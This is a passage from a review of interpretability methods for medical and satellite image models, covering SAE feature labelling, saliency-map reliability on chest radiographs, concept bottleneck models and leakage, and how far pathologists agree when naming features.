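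GPT-4.1 made similar mistakes with the known face attributes. It described the direction for red lipstick as "Dark/Black Lipstick" and the one for dark hair as "Visible natural hair (no head coverings)". Anyone can spot these mistakes by looking at a few faces, but spotting a similar one in tissue images takes training.

Some problems in specialist images can be described without specialist words. For example, one tissue feature, labelled "Blurred tissue architecture", scored 95%, and Meissen and colleagues classify it as an artefact of the dataset. General-purpose tools may be useful for finding such shortcuts, since blur, pen marks and text look much the same on a slide as in a photograph.

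### Features learned from everyday photographs

A general-purpose tool can also lack features for a specialist domain, as well as names for them. In *NeuronEye*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) used SAE features to help a vision-language model answer questions. They trained the autoencoder inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B on VQAv2, a collection of questions about everyday photographs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a short label for each feature, and software sorted the features into 64 groups by the meaning of their labels. For each new question, a small added network picks the five groups that seem most relevant. The software then strengthens the features in these groups in the image patches where they are most active. For example, when the question is whether all the players are wearing black shirts, it strengthens features for clothing and human bodies.

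This raised accuracy from 78.5% to 81.6% on CV-Bench, a test of counting and spatial reasoning. On OmniMedVQA-Mini, a set of questions about medical images, accuracy fell from 65.3% to 63.1%. Accuracy on anatomy questions hardly changed, but it fell from 63.7% to 60.9% on disease diagnosis and from 71.7% to 66.2% on "other biological attributes".

Yan and colleagues conclude that features learned from everyday photographs may not fully cover medical concepts. That is plausible, but the drop in medical performance is small and could have other causes. For example, the network that picks the groups also learned from everyday questions, so it may pick the wrong groups even when useful features exist. The method also hurt some results on ordinary images. On another model, LLaVA-1.6-7B, it reduced counting accuracy from 63.3% to 55.0%. Yan and colleagues suggest building separate vocabularies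 for fields such as medical imaging. If that reversed the drop in medical performance, it would be much better evidence that missing features caused it.

### Generated images that look real and images that are right

LINE and some other labelling tools test a feature's proposed name by generating images from it, so they need a generator that can draw specialist findings. In 2022, general-purpose image generators could not do this reliably. In *Medical domain knowledge in domain-agnostic generative AI*, Kather, Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues (2022) tested GLIDE, an early text-to-image model. A pathologist in training, a radiologist and an internist looked at four images for each of 274 prompts and rated the best style and the best content among the four from 0 (completely wrong) to 4 (perfectly correct).

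Raters gave GLIDE's images of tissue slides a median score of 3 for style and 2 for content. Its X-ray, CT and MRI images scored significantly lower than every other category on both. Given a prompt for a histopathological image of the brain, GLIDE produced a slice through a whole brain in the colours of a stained slide. The raters agreed that they could tell most of the images from real ones with almost no effort.

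Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, tested two general-purpose image generators, OpenAI's gpt-image-2 and Google's gemini-3-pro-image-preview. They wrote prompts from the reports on 320 real radiographs that showed an enlarged heart, a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), fluid around the lung or pneumonia. For each prompt, each generator made one image from the text alone and one from the text plus a normal radiograph of a patient of the same sex and similar age. Four radiologists viewed the 1,280 generated images and the 320 real ones, one at a time, and judged whether each was real.

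The radiologists recognised 45.0% of the generated images as generated and correctly judged 92.4% of the real ones to be real. They recognised 34.0% of the generated images when the generator had started from a normal radiograph, and 56.1% when it had only the text. The lower figure is less relevant to a tool like LINE, which generates images from text alone. Generated images of collapsed lungs were the easiest to recognise, perhaps because the generators render the fine line at the edge of the lung poorly. When the radiologists later saw the images they had missed side by side with real ones, they picked out the generated image about 80% of the time.

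However, an image can look real without showing the right finding. The radiologists knew which finding each image should contain and judged only whether the image was real or generated. Wang and colleagues state that they did not test whether the disease, its severity or its extent was correct. In one real case, the heart took up 65% of the chest's width. If a generator drew a normal-sized heart for that prompt, the image could still pass as a real radiograph. A crude drawing of an enlarged heart would be more useful for testing a label, provided that the model under study responded to it.

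To test whether generated images show the correct findings, an auditor can ask radiologists which findings they see. In *RoentMod* (2026), which describes a tool that edits chest radiographs, two radiologists read 800 edited images and marked each of eight findings as present, absent or unsure. If radiologists did the same for images from a general-purpose generator, an auditor would know which feature names the generator can be used to test. The auditor would also need to know whether the generator adds other findings, because a feature might respond to those instead.

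### Saliency maps, which need no words

A saliency map avoids the need to name features by highlighting places in the image. A radiologist can judge from experience whether a highlighted place makes sense, but the map can be wrong about what the model used.

In an early study, *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) ran four tests on eight saliency-map methods for chest radiographs. Every method failed at least one test. They measured how well each map located the abnormality and whether the map changed when they replaced the model's learned weights with random ones. They also compared maps from two separately trained models of the same design, and maps from models of different designs.

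As a baseline for collapsed lungs, Arun and colleagues averaged the outlines that experts had drawn on other patients' images and used the result as the map for every patient. This fixed map scored 0.142 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which matched or beat most of the saliency methods. The best saliency method, XRAI, scored 0.224, and a network trained on the outlines scored 0.404. XRAI also failed the test with random weights, because its maps changed too little when random weights replaced everything the model had learned. Much of XRAI's accuracy therefore probably comes from the image itself rather than from the model.

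Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta led a larger comparison with human readers in 2022. It covered seven saliency methods, and the maps did worse than clinicians, according to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*.

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (November 2026), Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria still found the gap when they used the radiologists' markings from that benchmark. They trained two classifiers on radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and made maps with Grad-CAM, a widely used method. The map's hottest point fell inside the outline for 57.5% of findings with a convolutional network and 38.1% with a vision transformer. Radiologists who marked one point per finding hit the outline 88.8% of the time. Results varied a lot between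 findings. With the convolutional network, the hottest point fell inside the outline of an enlarged heart 96% of the time in NIH radiographs, but inside the outline of thickened lung lining only 5% of the time in radiographs from Hanoi.

Chapagai and colleagues also asked whether a map can warn a user that a prediction is wrong. They measured how strongly each map concentrates on the chest:

E = (share of the heat inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the region covers)

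For example, if the chest covers 60% of the image and holds 90% of the heat, E is 1.5. If E were a useful warning sign, correct detections would tend to have higher values than false alarms. By chance, a randomly chosen correct detection would have a higher E than a randomly chosen false alarm 50% of the time. For the convolutional network, this happened 48% of the time at the NIH, 49% at Stanford and 62% in Hanoi. The model's confidence did better than E at all three sites, and was higher for the correct detection 61% to 69% of the time.

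Adding E to a warning rule based on confidence never improved it by more than about one percentage point, and in Hanoi made it worse. At the NIH, predictions whose maps concentrated more on the chest were slightly more often wrong, so the rule learned to treat such maps as a sign of error, but in Hanoi the opposite held. A map that highlights a sensible place is therefore little reason to trust the prediction. The study does not rule out that radiologists could get more from the maps, since E measures only whether the heat is in the chest and the study had no human readers.

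### When a badly placed map may be accurate

A saliency map can miss the lesion and still be accurate. If the model relies on a shortcut elsewhere in the image, the map should highlight that shortcut. Tests that compare maps with radiologists' outlines of the lesion can't distinguish this case from a faulty saliency method.

Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, classified three types of brain tumour in MRI scans. Their baseline model recognised 95% of pituitary tumours, but the hottest point of its Grad-CAM map lay inside the tumour only 7% of the time. Earlier work had shown that tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from parts of the image outside the tumour, such as the anatomy visible in the chosen slice. The model may have used those parts, but Akter and colleagues do not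 establish that it did.

They then trained a second model with the added goal of giving consistent maps when the image is flipped or cropped. Across all tumours, the hottest point now lay inside the tumour 36% of the time, up from 27%. To test whether the maps were also more faithful to the model, they removed or restored image regions in order of heat and measured how the prediction changed. One measure improved from 0.73 to 0.78, another worsened from 0.36 to 0.41 (lower is better), and a third stayed at 0.57. So the maps agreed better with the radiologists, but it is unclear whether they described the model any better.

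Newer vision-language models still have this problem. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) asked such models whether a chest radiograph showed a given finding. To map which parts of the image mattered, they covered each of 256 patches in turn and recorded how much the answer shifted. They compared this map with the model's attention map, which shows how much weight the model gives each patch while it processes the image and the question. The correlation was −0.10 for MedGemma, a medical model from Google, and −0.12 for Qwen3-VL, a general model tested on a coarser grid. On a second dataset, MedGemma's correlation was +0.06. Correlations this close to zero mean the attention map gives almost no information about which patches affect the answer.

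A third model, LLaVA-RAD, had a correlation of +0.14, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so it hardly used the image and a map had little to explain. Sadanandan and Behzadan also tested two classifiers trained on chest radiographs. Their maps matched the radiologists' outlines better than shuffled maps did, but only 21% of the heat in one classifier's maps fell inside the outlines, about the same as for the best map from a vision-language model.

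Some reports are much more favourable. In *PulmoX-Net* (2026), clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps from a chest radiograph classifier and found that 95% at least partly matched the expected region. All 100 came from correct predictions, so the review cannot show whether the maps look different when the model is wrong. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) reports that the hottest point of the heat map lay inside the lesion in 91% of 912 images. Three radiologists' accuracy also rose from 96.7% to 99.9% when they saw the maps, but they had already read the same scans once without them, so familiarity may explain some of the gain. The agreement with the lesions suggests that maps can work on some tasks and that an auditor needs to test the particular system.

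### Which failures better general models can fix

Image quality is improving quickly. In 2022, doctors recognised most of GLIDE's images as generated at a glance, but by 2026 radiologists failed to spot more than half of the generated radiographs. The generated findings may have become more accurate too, but realism alone can't establish that. Vocabulary is probably also improving, since GPT-4.1 could already suggest a term like "hyaline cartilage matrix" and newer models have overtaken it. GPT-4.1's scores on tissue and satellite scenes therefore don't set a limit on what newer models can do.

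Other failures depend less on the model's knowledge. A better language model given only empty slides will describe them more accurately but still miss the weakly stained tissue. Showing it a wider range of images helps, as it already did with GPT-4.1. More knowledge also doesn't determine what a satellite scene of open water should look like without the water. Wrong labels that are closely related to the right one will also keep scoring well unless the test includes images where one pattern appears without the other. For tissue, choosing those images takes someone who can distinguish the two patterns.

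There is little sign so far that saliency maps become more reliable as models improve. The 2026 chest study used the same kind of convolutional network and saliency method that researchers were testing in 2020, so its similar results are not surprising. The vision-language models are newer, but their attention maps were no more reliable, whether the model was general or medical. A more capable model may give better answers about a radiograph, but researchers still need to test separately whether the regions highlighted in its heat map affect those answers.

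## Do models trained on a field's own images and reports supply the missing words?

Researchers can replace the parts of a labelling tool that lack specialist knowledge. In CLIP-Dissect, they can replace the list of common English words with a list of clinical terms, and the general CLIP model with a version trained on the field's images and reports. For satellite images, the names might come from the legends of land-cover maps.

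The labeller is the model that supplies or matches the names, and the target is the model whose features it names. Either can be a general or a specialist model. Studies often change both at once, which makes it hard to tell which change helped.

### A clinical word list for mammograms

*Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (Salahuddin, Dorszewski and colleagues, 2025) makes both replacements for breast X-rays. Its labeller, Mammo-CLIP, learned to match mammograms to text. Some of the text came from radiologists' reports. For a public collection without reports, software generated the text by filling in templates with the recorded findings. The researchers compiled 763 candidate names with two radiologists. Of these, 369 concern mammography and come partly from BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary for reporting breast images. The other 394 are ordinary words for colours, materials, objects and nature. A name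 counts as learned if its match with a neuron's activations is at least the average for that layer.

Salahuddin and colleagues mainly examined Mammo-CLIP's own image network. By their measure, it had learned 240 of the 369 mammography terms and 58 of the 394 ordinary words. After they set aside near-duplicates of learned terms, 54 missed mammography terms remained. Of these, 24 describe ultrasound or MRI findings, so it is unsurprising that the network missed them. Another six concern architectural distortion, in which breast tissue looks pulled out of its normal arrangement. Salahuddin and colleagues suggest that this sign is subtle and may be rare in the training data. A tool gap can therefore persist even when the lexicon contains the word and the labeller was trained on the field's own images and reports.

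The labels were also less precise than they looked. For one neuron, the five best names all contained the word "calcification", and all five of its top images showed calcifications. A radiologist confirmed three of the names but not the other two. "Secretory calcification" did not appear in the images, and "stable calcification" can't be judged from a single image because "stable" means unchanged since an earlier one. The labeller may have matched only the word "calcification" and not the rest of the phrase.

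Salahuddin and colleagues also compared Mammo-CLIP with a version whose image network had learned only from photographs. Mammo-CLIP matched more mammography terms, while the other version matched names such as "Shih-Tzu" and "goblet". However, this comparison changed the labeller as well as the target. When they used ordinary CLIP as the labeller and photographs as the test images, the network trained on photographs matched more terms of both kinds. The number of concepts a network appears to have learned therefore depends on the labeller and the test images as well as on the network itself.

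Researchers later reproduced the main results and applied the method to an in-house classifier, a ResNet101 built for a breast-screening project. Its neurons matched the names less closely than Mammo-CLIP's did, and more of them matched ordinary words. The researchers suggested that models trained on images alone may be harder to explain to clinicians than models trained with text. They may be right, but Mammo-CLIP had an advantage because it shared an image network with the labeller. Some of the difference may only show that the ResNet101 represents mammograms differently. An auditor's target model, like the ResNet101, would usually have no connection to the labeller.

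### More specific names for skin lesions

Like Meissen and colleagues, *Contrastive Semantic Projection* uses contrast images to keep incidental details out of the labels. For each image that strongly activates a feature, the software finds a similar one that activates it weakly. WhyLesion-CLIP turns the two images into vectors of length 1, p and c. The software then subtracts some of what they share:

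v = p − γ(p · c)c

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the software subtracts. The software averages the resulting vectors over all the pairs, weighting stronger activations more heavily, and chooses the name whose vector best matches the average. For one feature, several other methods chose "trichoscopic close-up", which describes how the picture was taken. The weakly activating images were also close-ups of this kind, so the subtraction reduced that property's influence, and the new method chose "longitudinal nail streaks".

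*Contrastive Semantic Projection* tested 64 SAE features from WhyLesion-CLIP. It used DermLIP, a second dermatology model, to score how well real images matched each feature's label, then correlated those scores with the feature's activations.

| Names available | CLIP-Dissect | Subtraction, γ = 0.5 | Subtraction, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight diagnoses | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Plus names written from active images | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
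| Plus names written from active and contrast images | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

Better names helped the new method considerably, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect was about the size of the statistical uncertainty in each score. Full subtraction (γ = 1) did worse because the paired images were so alike. Their average similarity was 0.96, so full subtraction leaves a vector only 0.28 long and removes most of the useful information too.

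The extra names came from GPT-5.2, a general OpenAI model. The researchers chose it because the smaller general models they had used for photographs gave generic, non-medical labels. The dermatology model only matched the names to images. The study used it throughout, so the table doesn't show how much worse ordinary CLIP would have been.

### Does the target need medical training?

The model being interpreted may not need training in the field. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) compared DINOv3, the general model that Meissen and colleagues used, with BiomedParse, a biomedical one. They trained SAEs on both models' vectors for 909,873 CT and MRI slices, then selected the 100 features from each model that responded most consistently to particular organs. Google's medical model MedGemma wrote a description of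 each feature from five images and their metadata. In a separate run, MedGemma was given the same images and had to pick the right description from five options.

The right description ranked first for 83 of DINOv3's features and 70 of BiomedParse's, compared with about 20 by guessing. DINOv3's features were also more specific to particular organs. Wesp and colleagues suggest that the richness of a model's features matters more for interpretability than training on the field's own data.

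This is encouraging for auditors, since many specialist systems build on general models. But the test was easy. It covered only the best features, and the wrong descriptions came from other features chosen at random, so the choice might be between descriptions of a brain MRI and an abdominal CT. MedGemma also had metadata, including the scan type and anatomy, when it wrote the descriptions. Because the scans show normal anatomy and no disease, the result provides little evidence about whether either model has nameable features for subtle abnormalities.

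### Most features of a report-writing model remain unexplained

A less selective study gave much worse results. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025) examined MAIRA-2, which writes the findings section of chest radiograph reports. The team trained an SAE with 16,384 features on vectors from the model's middle layer and tried to label almost all of the features. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote each label from 50 examples. To test each label, a language model used it to predict whether the feature was active in up to 200 new examples.

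Only 288 features, or 1.8%, had labels with an F1 score above 0.75, while 7,500, or 46%, had labels that scored below 0.5, the level expected from guessing. The good labels included "Aortic tortuosity or calcification identified in chest imaging", which scored 0.89. Other good labels described the style of reports, such as the use of "however", which scored 0.93. Many poor labels described the task in general, and 17 features shared the label "Comparative analysis of current and prior imaging findings".

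These figures don't mean that 46% of the features represent patterns unknown to radiologists. GPT-4o saw only the text that accompanied the radiographs, because Bouzid and colleagues doubted that such models could read the images reliably. If a feature responded to something visible that the text left out, GPT-4o could not identify it. The features may also be poor, since an SAE can split one concept across several features or mix several concepts in one.

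The study also provides less evidence about images than it may seem to. To train the SAE, Bouzid and colleagues kept only the last vector of each image but the vectors for most of the text. By their figures, an average case supplied about 219 vectors, at most three of them from images. The text vectors can carry information from the image, because MAIRA-2 processes text and images together, but many features probably concern wording.

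Even a good label did not give reliable control over the reports. Bouzid and colleagues strengthened individual features and had a language model judge how the reports changed. For the best feature, only 11.3% of reports showed the change expected from its label and no other change. Strengthening the feature labelled "Immediate notification of findings by telephone upon discovery" rarely produced the change described in the label, and it added a collapsed lung and fluid to one report. Bouzid and colleagues say the cause could be the SAE, the label or the way they strengthened the feature.

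### Models that must predict through named concepts

Instead of naming features after training, developers can build a concept bottleneck model, which must predict through named concepts. A neural network first gives the image a score for each concept, such as "irregular border". A simple layer, usually linear, then combines these scores into a score for each class r:

score(r) = w₁ᵣc₁ + w₂ᵣc₂ + … + w_Kᵣc_K + bᵣ

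Here c₁ to c_K are the concept scores, and the weights w and offset b are learned. Each product is one concept's contribution to the decision. A user who disagrees with a concept score can change it and see whether the predicted class changes. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" in a skin lesion and diagnosed basal cell carcinoma. Setting that score to zero corrected the diagnosis.

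The original design requires people to mark every concept on the training images, which is expensive in medicine. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) replaced this work with two general models. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, generated candidate concept names from prompts such as "List the most important features for recognizing something as a {class}". Software deleted names that were too long, too similar to a class name or to each other, or apparently absent from the images. The second model, CLIP, then rated how well each image matched each remaining name, and the network learned to produce scores that follow these ratings.

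This worked well on photographs, with 72.0% accuracy on ImageNet compared with 76.1% for the standard network. But for medical datasets whose concepts people have already marked, Oikarinen and colleagues recommend using those concepts instead. They warn that the method works best in domains where CLIP performs well. They also warn that a list written by a language model may omit important concepts because the model lacks specialist knowledge, and suggest involving an expert in that case.

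Later results support this advice. For skin lesions, De Santis and colleagues found that language models often generated concepts that no image can show, such as "warm to the touch", or that the images did not contain, such as "medical report". *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (Harmanani, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared several designs on breast cancer. The AUC here is the probability that a model scores a malignant case higher than a benign one.

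| Model | Source of concepts | Ultrasound (AUC, %) | Mammography (AUC, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without a bottleneck | none | 93.5 | 82.4 |
| CLIP with a bottleneck | expert markings | 91.8 | 81.8 |
| Original bottleneck design | expert markings | 84.8 | 79.6 |
| Label-free bottleneck | language model | 60.0 | 70.0 |

The label-free model did little better than chance on ultrasound. The models differ in more than their concepts, so the concept list may not explain the whole gap. With expert markings and a strong image network, adding the bottleneck lowered performance by less than two points, but on photographs of 200 bird species the same change reduced accuracy from 85.7% to 67.0%. Separating benign from malignant lesions may need fewer concepts than separating 200 species.

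Harmanani and colleagues' own system scored higher, at 94.2% on ultrasound and 84.0% on mammography, but it has no strict bottleneck. It diagnoses directly from image features while also predicting the concepts. A language model then writes an explanation from the diagnosis, the concepts and clinical guidelines. That explanation may be medically sound but not describe what led to the diagnosis.

### Unnamed information in the concept scores

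Even a strict bottleneck may not restrict a model to the named concepts. In an invented example, a network scores lesions with an irregular border at 0.90 if they come from one hospital's scanner and 0.95 if they come from a second hospital's. Both scores correctly indicate an irregular border. If the second hospital treats more cancer patients, the final layer can use the extra 0.05 as a sign of cancer. An auditor would see that "irregular border" contributed to the diagnosis, but not that the scanner did.

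Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the task as

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

where Cᵢ is the true value of a concept, Ĉᵢ the model's score for it, Y the correct class, and I the amount of information that one quantity gives about another. In other words, the score reveals more about the answer than the concept itself does. Scores can also leak information about other concepts.

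Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, measured leakage on three non-medical image datasets. They ranked the concepts from least to most related to the answer. They trained one simple classifier on the true values of the first few concepts and another on the model's scores for the same concepts. If the second classifier does better, the scores contain information that the true values don't. They repeated this, adding more concepts each time, and averaged the gains on a scale from 0 to 1.

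One task was to predict whether a celebrity's photograph was labelled "male" or "female" from 39 other attributes, such as hair colour and glasses. A bottleneck trained on human markings had a leakage of 0.41, while one trained on the output of an automatic object detector had a leakage of 0.92 but predicted the label slightly better. On bird photographs, leakage was at most 0.10 for every design, so the problem depends heavily on the task. In general, a model could predict accurately and still have poor concepts. On computer-generated shapes, Debole and colleagues found that the label-free design had an F1 score of 0.96 for the final answer, close to the human-marked design's 0.99. But the AUC for its concepts was 0.31, compared with 0.99 for the human-marked design.

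De Santis and colleagues replaced the concepts in an earlier bottleneck model for birds with random words, and the model still nearly matched an ordinary classifier while using only one or two "concepts" per prediction. The training procedure had looked for each concept only in images of the classes assigned to it, so learning a concept was almost the same as learning a class, whatever the word. Accuracy fell substantially when they looked for each concept in all the images.

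A low leakage score also does not prove that a model's concepts explain its decision. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes measuring both kinds of leakage with information theory, and *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applies two such scores to four designs. One design scored close to zero only because it predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts.

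### Concepts taken from the model itself

Recent versions start with what a model has already learned. De Santis and colleagues trained an SAE on an ordinary classifier and had GPT-4.1 name each feature. A name is only a hypothesis about what a feature does, so GPT-4.1 also marked each named concept as present or absent in up to about 1,000 images. A new layer trained to predict these markings served as the bottleneck instead of the SAE features. To limit leakage, they made the final layer so sparse that, on average, five concepts accounted for at least 95% of the contributions to a class.

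On skin lesions, this model was 72.8% accurate, compared with 64.6% for the best earlier bottleneck and 79.4% for the original classifier. Allowing more concepts raised accuracy, but on birds, random words did about as well as real names when there were ten or more concepts. In MIT's *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* (2026), De Santis acknowledges that uninterpretable models still perform better.

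The resulting bottleneck is also a new model. If a hospital uses the original classifier, the bottleneck's explanations describe only an approximation of it, and the seven-point gap in accuracy shows that the two models often disagree. The concept names can be wrong too. Some concepts for moles referred to skin tone, probably because GPT-4.1 misread the highlighting that marked the active region, and no expert markings were available to check the concepts.

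*Concepts from Representations* (2026) also takes concepts from an SAE but has a language model score them before use. The prompt favours concepts that are visible, useful for telling classes apart and free of shortcuts such as backgrounds. This makes sense for building a better classifier, but the discarded concepts may matter most when auditing the original model, since they could include that model's shortcuts and any pattern the language model failed to recognise.

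### Can a model trained on reports name what no report mentions?

The main objection to field-trained labellers is that they are limited by the text they learn from. Radiologists report what they notice and consider relevant, in terms their colleagues know. A model trained on enough reports can learn what "architectural distortion" looks like, which would close a tool gap. But if nobody has noticed a pattern, no report describes it, so the model can't learn a name for it from the reports.

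The evidence mostly fits this objection. Mammo-CLIP Dissect can only return names from its list, and Bouzid and colleagues' labeller could only find patterns mentioned in the text. Reports can also add words for things the image does not show, such as the word "stable" or a note about a telephone call to the ward.

Evaluation can have the same limits. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025), in *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*, built a bottleneck for chest radiographs from phrases that radiologists chose and software found in reports. Its concepts agreed with the reports at an F1 score of 0.84, against 0.80 for a model that learned its concepts from reports without an expert. But if the model detects something real that the radiologist left out of the report, this measure counts it as an error. Rafferty and colleagues also had a radiologist rate the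 explanations for 60 radiographs, which avoids part of this problem.

However, the objection applies more to names than to features. DINOv3 learned its features without reports, and Wesp and colleagues could still examine them with a medical labeller. Training on reports favours features that help match the text, but the network can still learn others. So a model may respond to an unreported pattern even if its labeller can't name it.

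A labeller that looks at images and writes freely may also be less limited than the objection suggests, because it can describe a new pattern in old words. Olah and colleagues did this when they named the high-low frequency detector. A vision-language model might describe "small dark nuclei along one edge of the gland" even if no pathologist had described that pattern before. The example labels in these studies describe familiar things, such as organs, tubes, calcifications and hair, but this is weak evidence against the possibility because the studies were not designed to recognise a new pattern.

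Researchers could test this more directly by removing every mention of a known finding from the training reports, training the labeller on the rest, and then giving it a feature that responds to that finding. If radiologists could recognise the finding from the labeller's description, missing words in the reports would be less of an obstacle than they seem. If the labeller instead gave the name of the closest finding still in the reports, that would support the objection and show what kind of wrong name to expect.

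### Labellers for satellite images

The same approach should be possible for Earth observation. *SPEX* (2025) calls vision-language models for satellite images a key trend, and *Data-Driven Vision-Language Models for Remote Sensing* (2026) surveys them. These models can describe a scene or answer questions about it, but it is unclear whether anyone has used one to label another model's features. Meissen and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for this, and Benson and colleagues used published maps.

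A simple test for ordinary satellite scenes would be to replace GPT-4.1 with an Earth-observation model in Meissen and colleagues' procedure. The test would be most informative if the target, images and scoring stayed the same and people who know the region checked the labels.

Maps have similar limits to reports, because their makers decide in advance which classes to record. A map with one class for cropland can't supply separate names for irrigated and rain-fed fields, even if a model's feature distinguishes them. More detailed maps or local records could supply those names, but not a name for a pattern that nobody has mapped, such as an early sign of drought stress that people on the ground haven't noticed yet.

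## How do experts name a model's features, and how far do they agree?

Most of the tools described so far take feature names from existing reports, maps or word lists. Experts can also look at the images and name the features themselves. Researchers organise this work in two ways. In feature-first naming, software collects images that strongly activate a feature, and an expert writes down what they share. In annotation-first naming, experts outline known structures on a set of images, and software then finds the features that are active inside the outlines.

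### Starting from features or from annotations

Le, Shen and colleagues (2024) applied a sparse autoencoder to the features of PLUTO, a pathology foundation model from the company PathAI. The autoencoder produced 3,072 features, and the researchers inspected 139 clusters by hand. One feature appeared to respond to plasma cells, a type of immune cell, and its correlation with plasma cell counts was about 0.7. These counts are a useful check because they do not depend on anyone's impression of the feature. The researchers did not test whether other pathologists would have chosen the same names.

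Zhao, Maliga and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional and interpretable representation of histology using AI foundation models*, also start from features, using another pathology model, UNI. Their software maps several features at once across a whole slide, in patches about 120 micrometres wide. According to Zafeiriou and colleagues, they combine these features with expert interpretation to describe the tissue in each part of the slide. This approach describes tissue as a mixture, whereas Le and colleagues' plasma-cell feature stands for one cell type. Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, worked on a much larger scale, with 120 million patches from 32 types of cancer. They linked hobnailing (a pattern in which cells bulge like the heads of nails) to mutations in the gene EGFR.

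Feature-first naming takes longer the more features there are. If a pathologist needed two minutes per feature (an invented figure), naming the prostate grader's 2,048 features would take about 68 hours, and three independent opinions would take over 200. The naming might have to be repeated after retraining, since a new autoencoder can learn different features.

*Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (2026) calls manual interpretation a bottleneck and automates it with a pathology vision-language model and a bank of general tissue concepts. The paper compares the results with pathologists' descriptions for seven tasks. Explanations that spread a classifier's evidence over many concepts were no better than random ones. Limiting them to a few concepts recovered much of the known morphology, though experts would still have to validate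 anything new.

Annotation-first naming takes more work at the start. In *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer* (Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues, 2025), 47 pathologists outlined structures on 1,015 cores (small discs of prostate tissue), with three pathologists working on each core. But other researchers can reuse such outlines, as Zafeiriou and colleagues did for their prostate grader without asking pathologists for new ones.

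The main drawback of annotation-first naming is that it can only name features that match a structure on the experts' list, which is why most of the prostate grader's features have no name. Feature-first naming can in principle name any feature, including one that responds to a scanner effect nobody would think to outline.

The names also depend on which images the experts annotate. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, applied Network Dissection to 123 neurons of a scene classifier, using two collections of photographs with outlined objects. For 60 of the neurons, the names differed greatly between the two collections. One neuron was named "pool table" using one collection and "horse" using the other.

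Feature-first naming can also produce wrong names, because an expert who is shown nine images and asked what they have in common will usually find an answer, even if the feature responds to something else or to nothing in particular. Annotation-first naming reduces this risk because pathologists draw the outlines without knowing what any feature responds to, though they may still look harder for a structure because it is on the list. Software that searches 2,048 features for a match will also find some by chance, so researchers need to test the matches on new images.

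### Measuring agreement beyond chance

Two experts who guessed would still agree on some images. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement we would expect by chance, pₑ, given how often each expert says yes:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Suppose two pathologists judge whether each of 100 images shows cribriform glands. They agree on 80 images, and each says yes to 50. The observed agreement is 0.80. If their answers were unrelated, both would say yes to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the images and both would say no to another 0.25, so the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

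Kappa can be much lower for a rare structure, even when raw agreement is the same. Suppose the pathologists again agree on 80 images, but each says yes to only 10. Chance agreement is now 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa is −0.11. All 80 agreements are on images where both pathologists said the structure was absent.

Disagreement limits how accurate the labels can be. In the first example, the two pathologists give opposite yes-or-no answers for 20 of the 100 images. If each image has a right answer, one of them is wrong on each of those 20, so their average accuracy is at most 90%. It could be lower, because both may be wrong on some of the other 80, which is why high agreement doesn't prove that a label is true.

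Low agreement can mean that the structure is hard to see, that somebody was careless, or that the term has no settled boundary. In the last case, some images have no right answer, and whether a feature should be called "cribriform" depends on whose usage we adopt. A feature that matched the first pathologist perfectly would match the second on only 80 of the 100 images. Asking more pathologists would measure the disagreement more precisely and might produce a majority, but would not by itself settle what the word should mean.

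### How far pathologists agree on prostate structures

In Mittmann and colleagues' data, agreement falls quickly as the terms become more specific. Their pathologists came from ten countries and had a median of 15 years' experience. One pathologist wrote the initial terminology and a panel of nine revised it, so everyone worked from the same list. The list has three levels: the Gleason patterns, the structures that define them, and finer subtypes of those structures.

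| Level of detail | Tissue with a clear majority label | Tissue on which all three agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Gleason pattern | 97.5% | 61.3% |
| Structure | 86.4% | 45.4% |
| Subtype of structure | 67.8% | 30.0% |

The agreement on patterns may be somewhat inflated because each core came with a Gleason score from other pathologists. However, Mittmann and colleagues encouraged the annotators to depart from that score when they disagreed with it.

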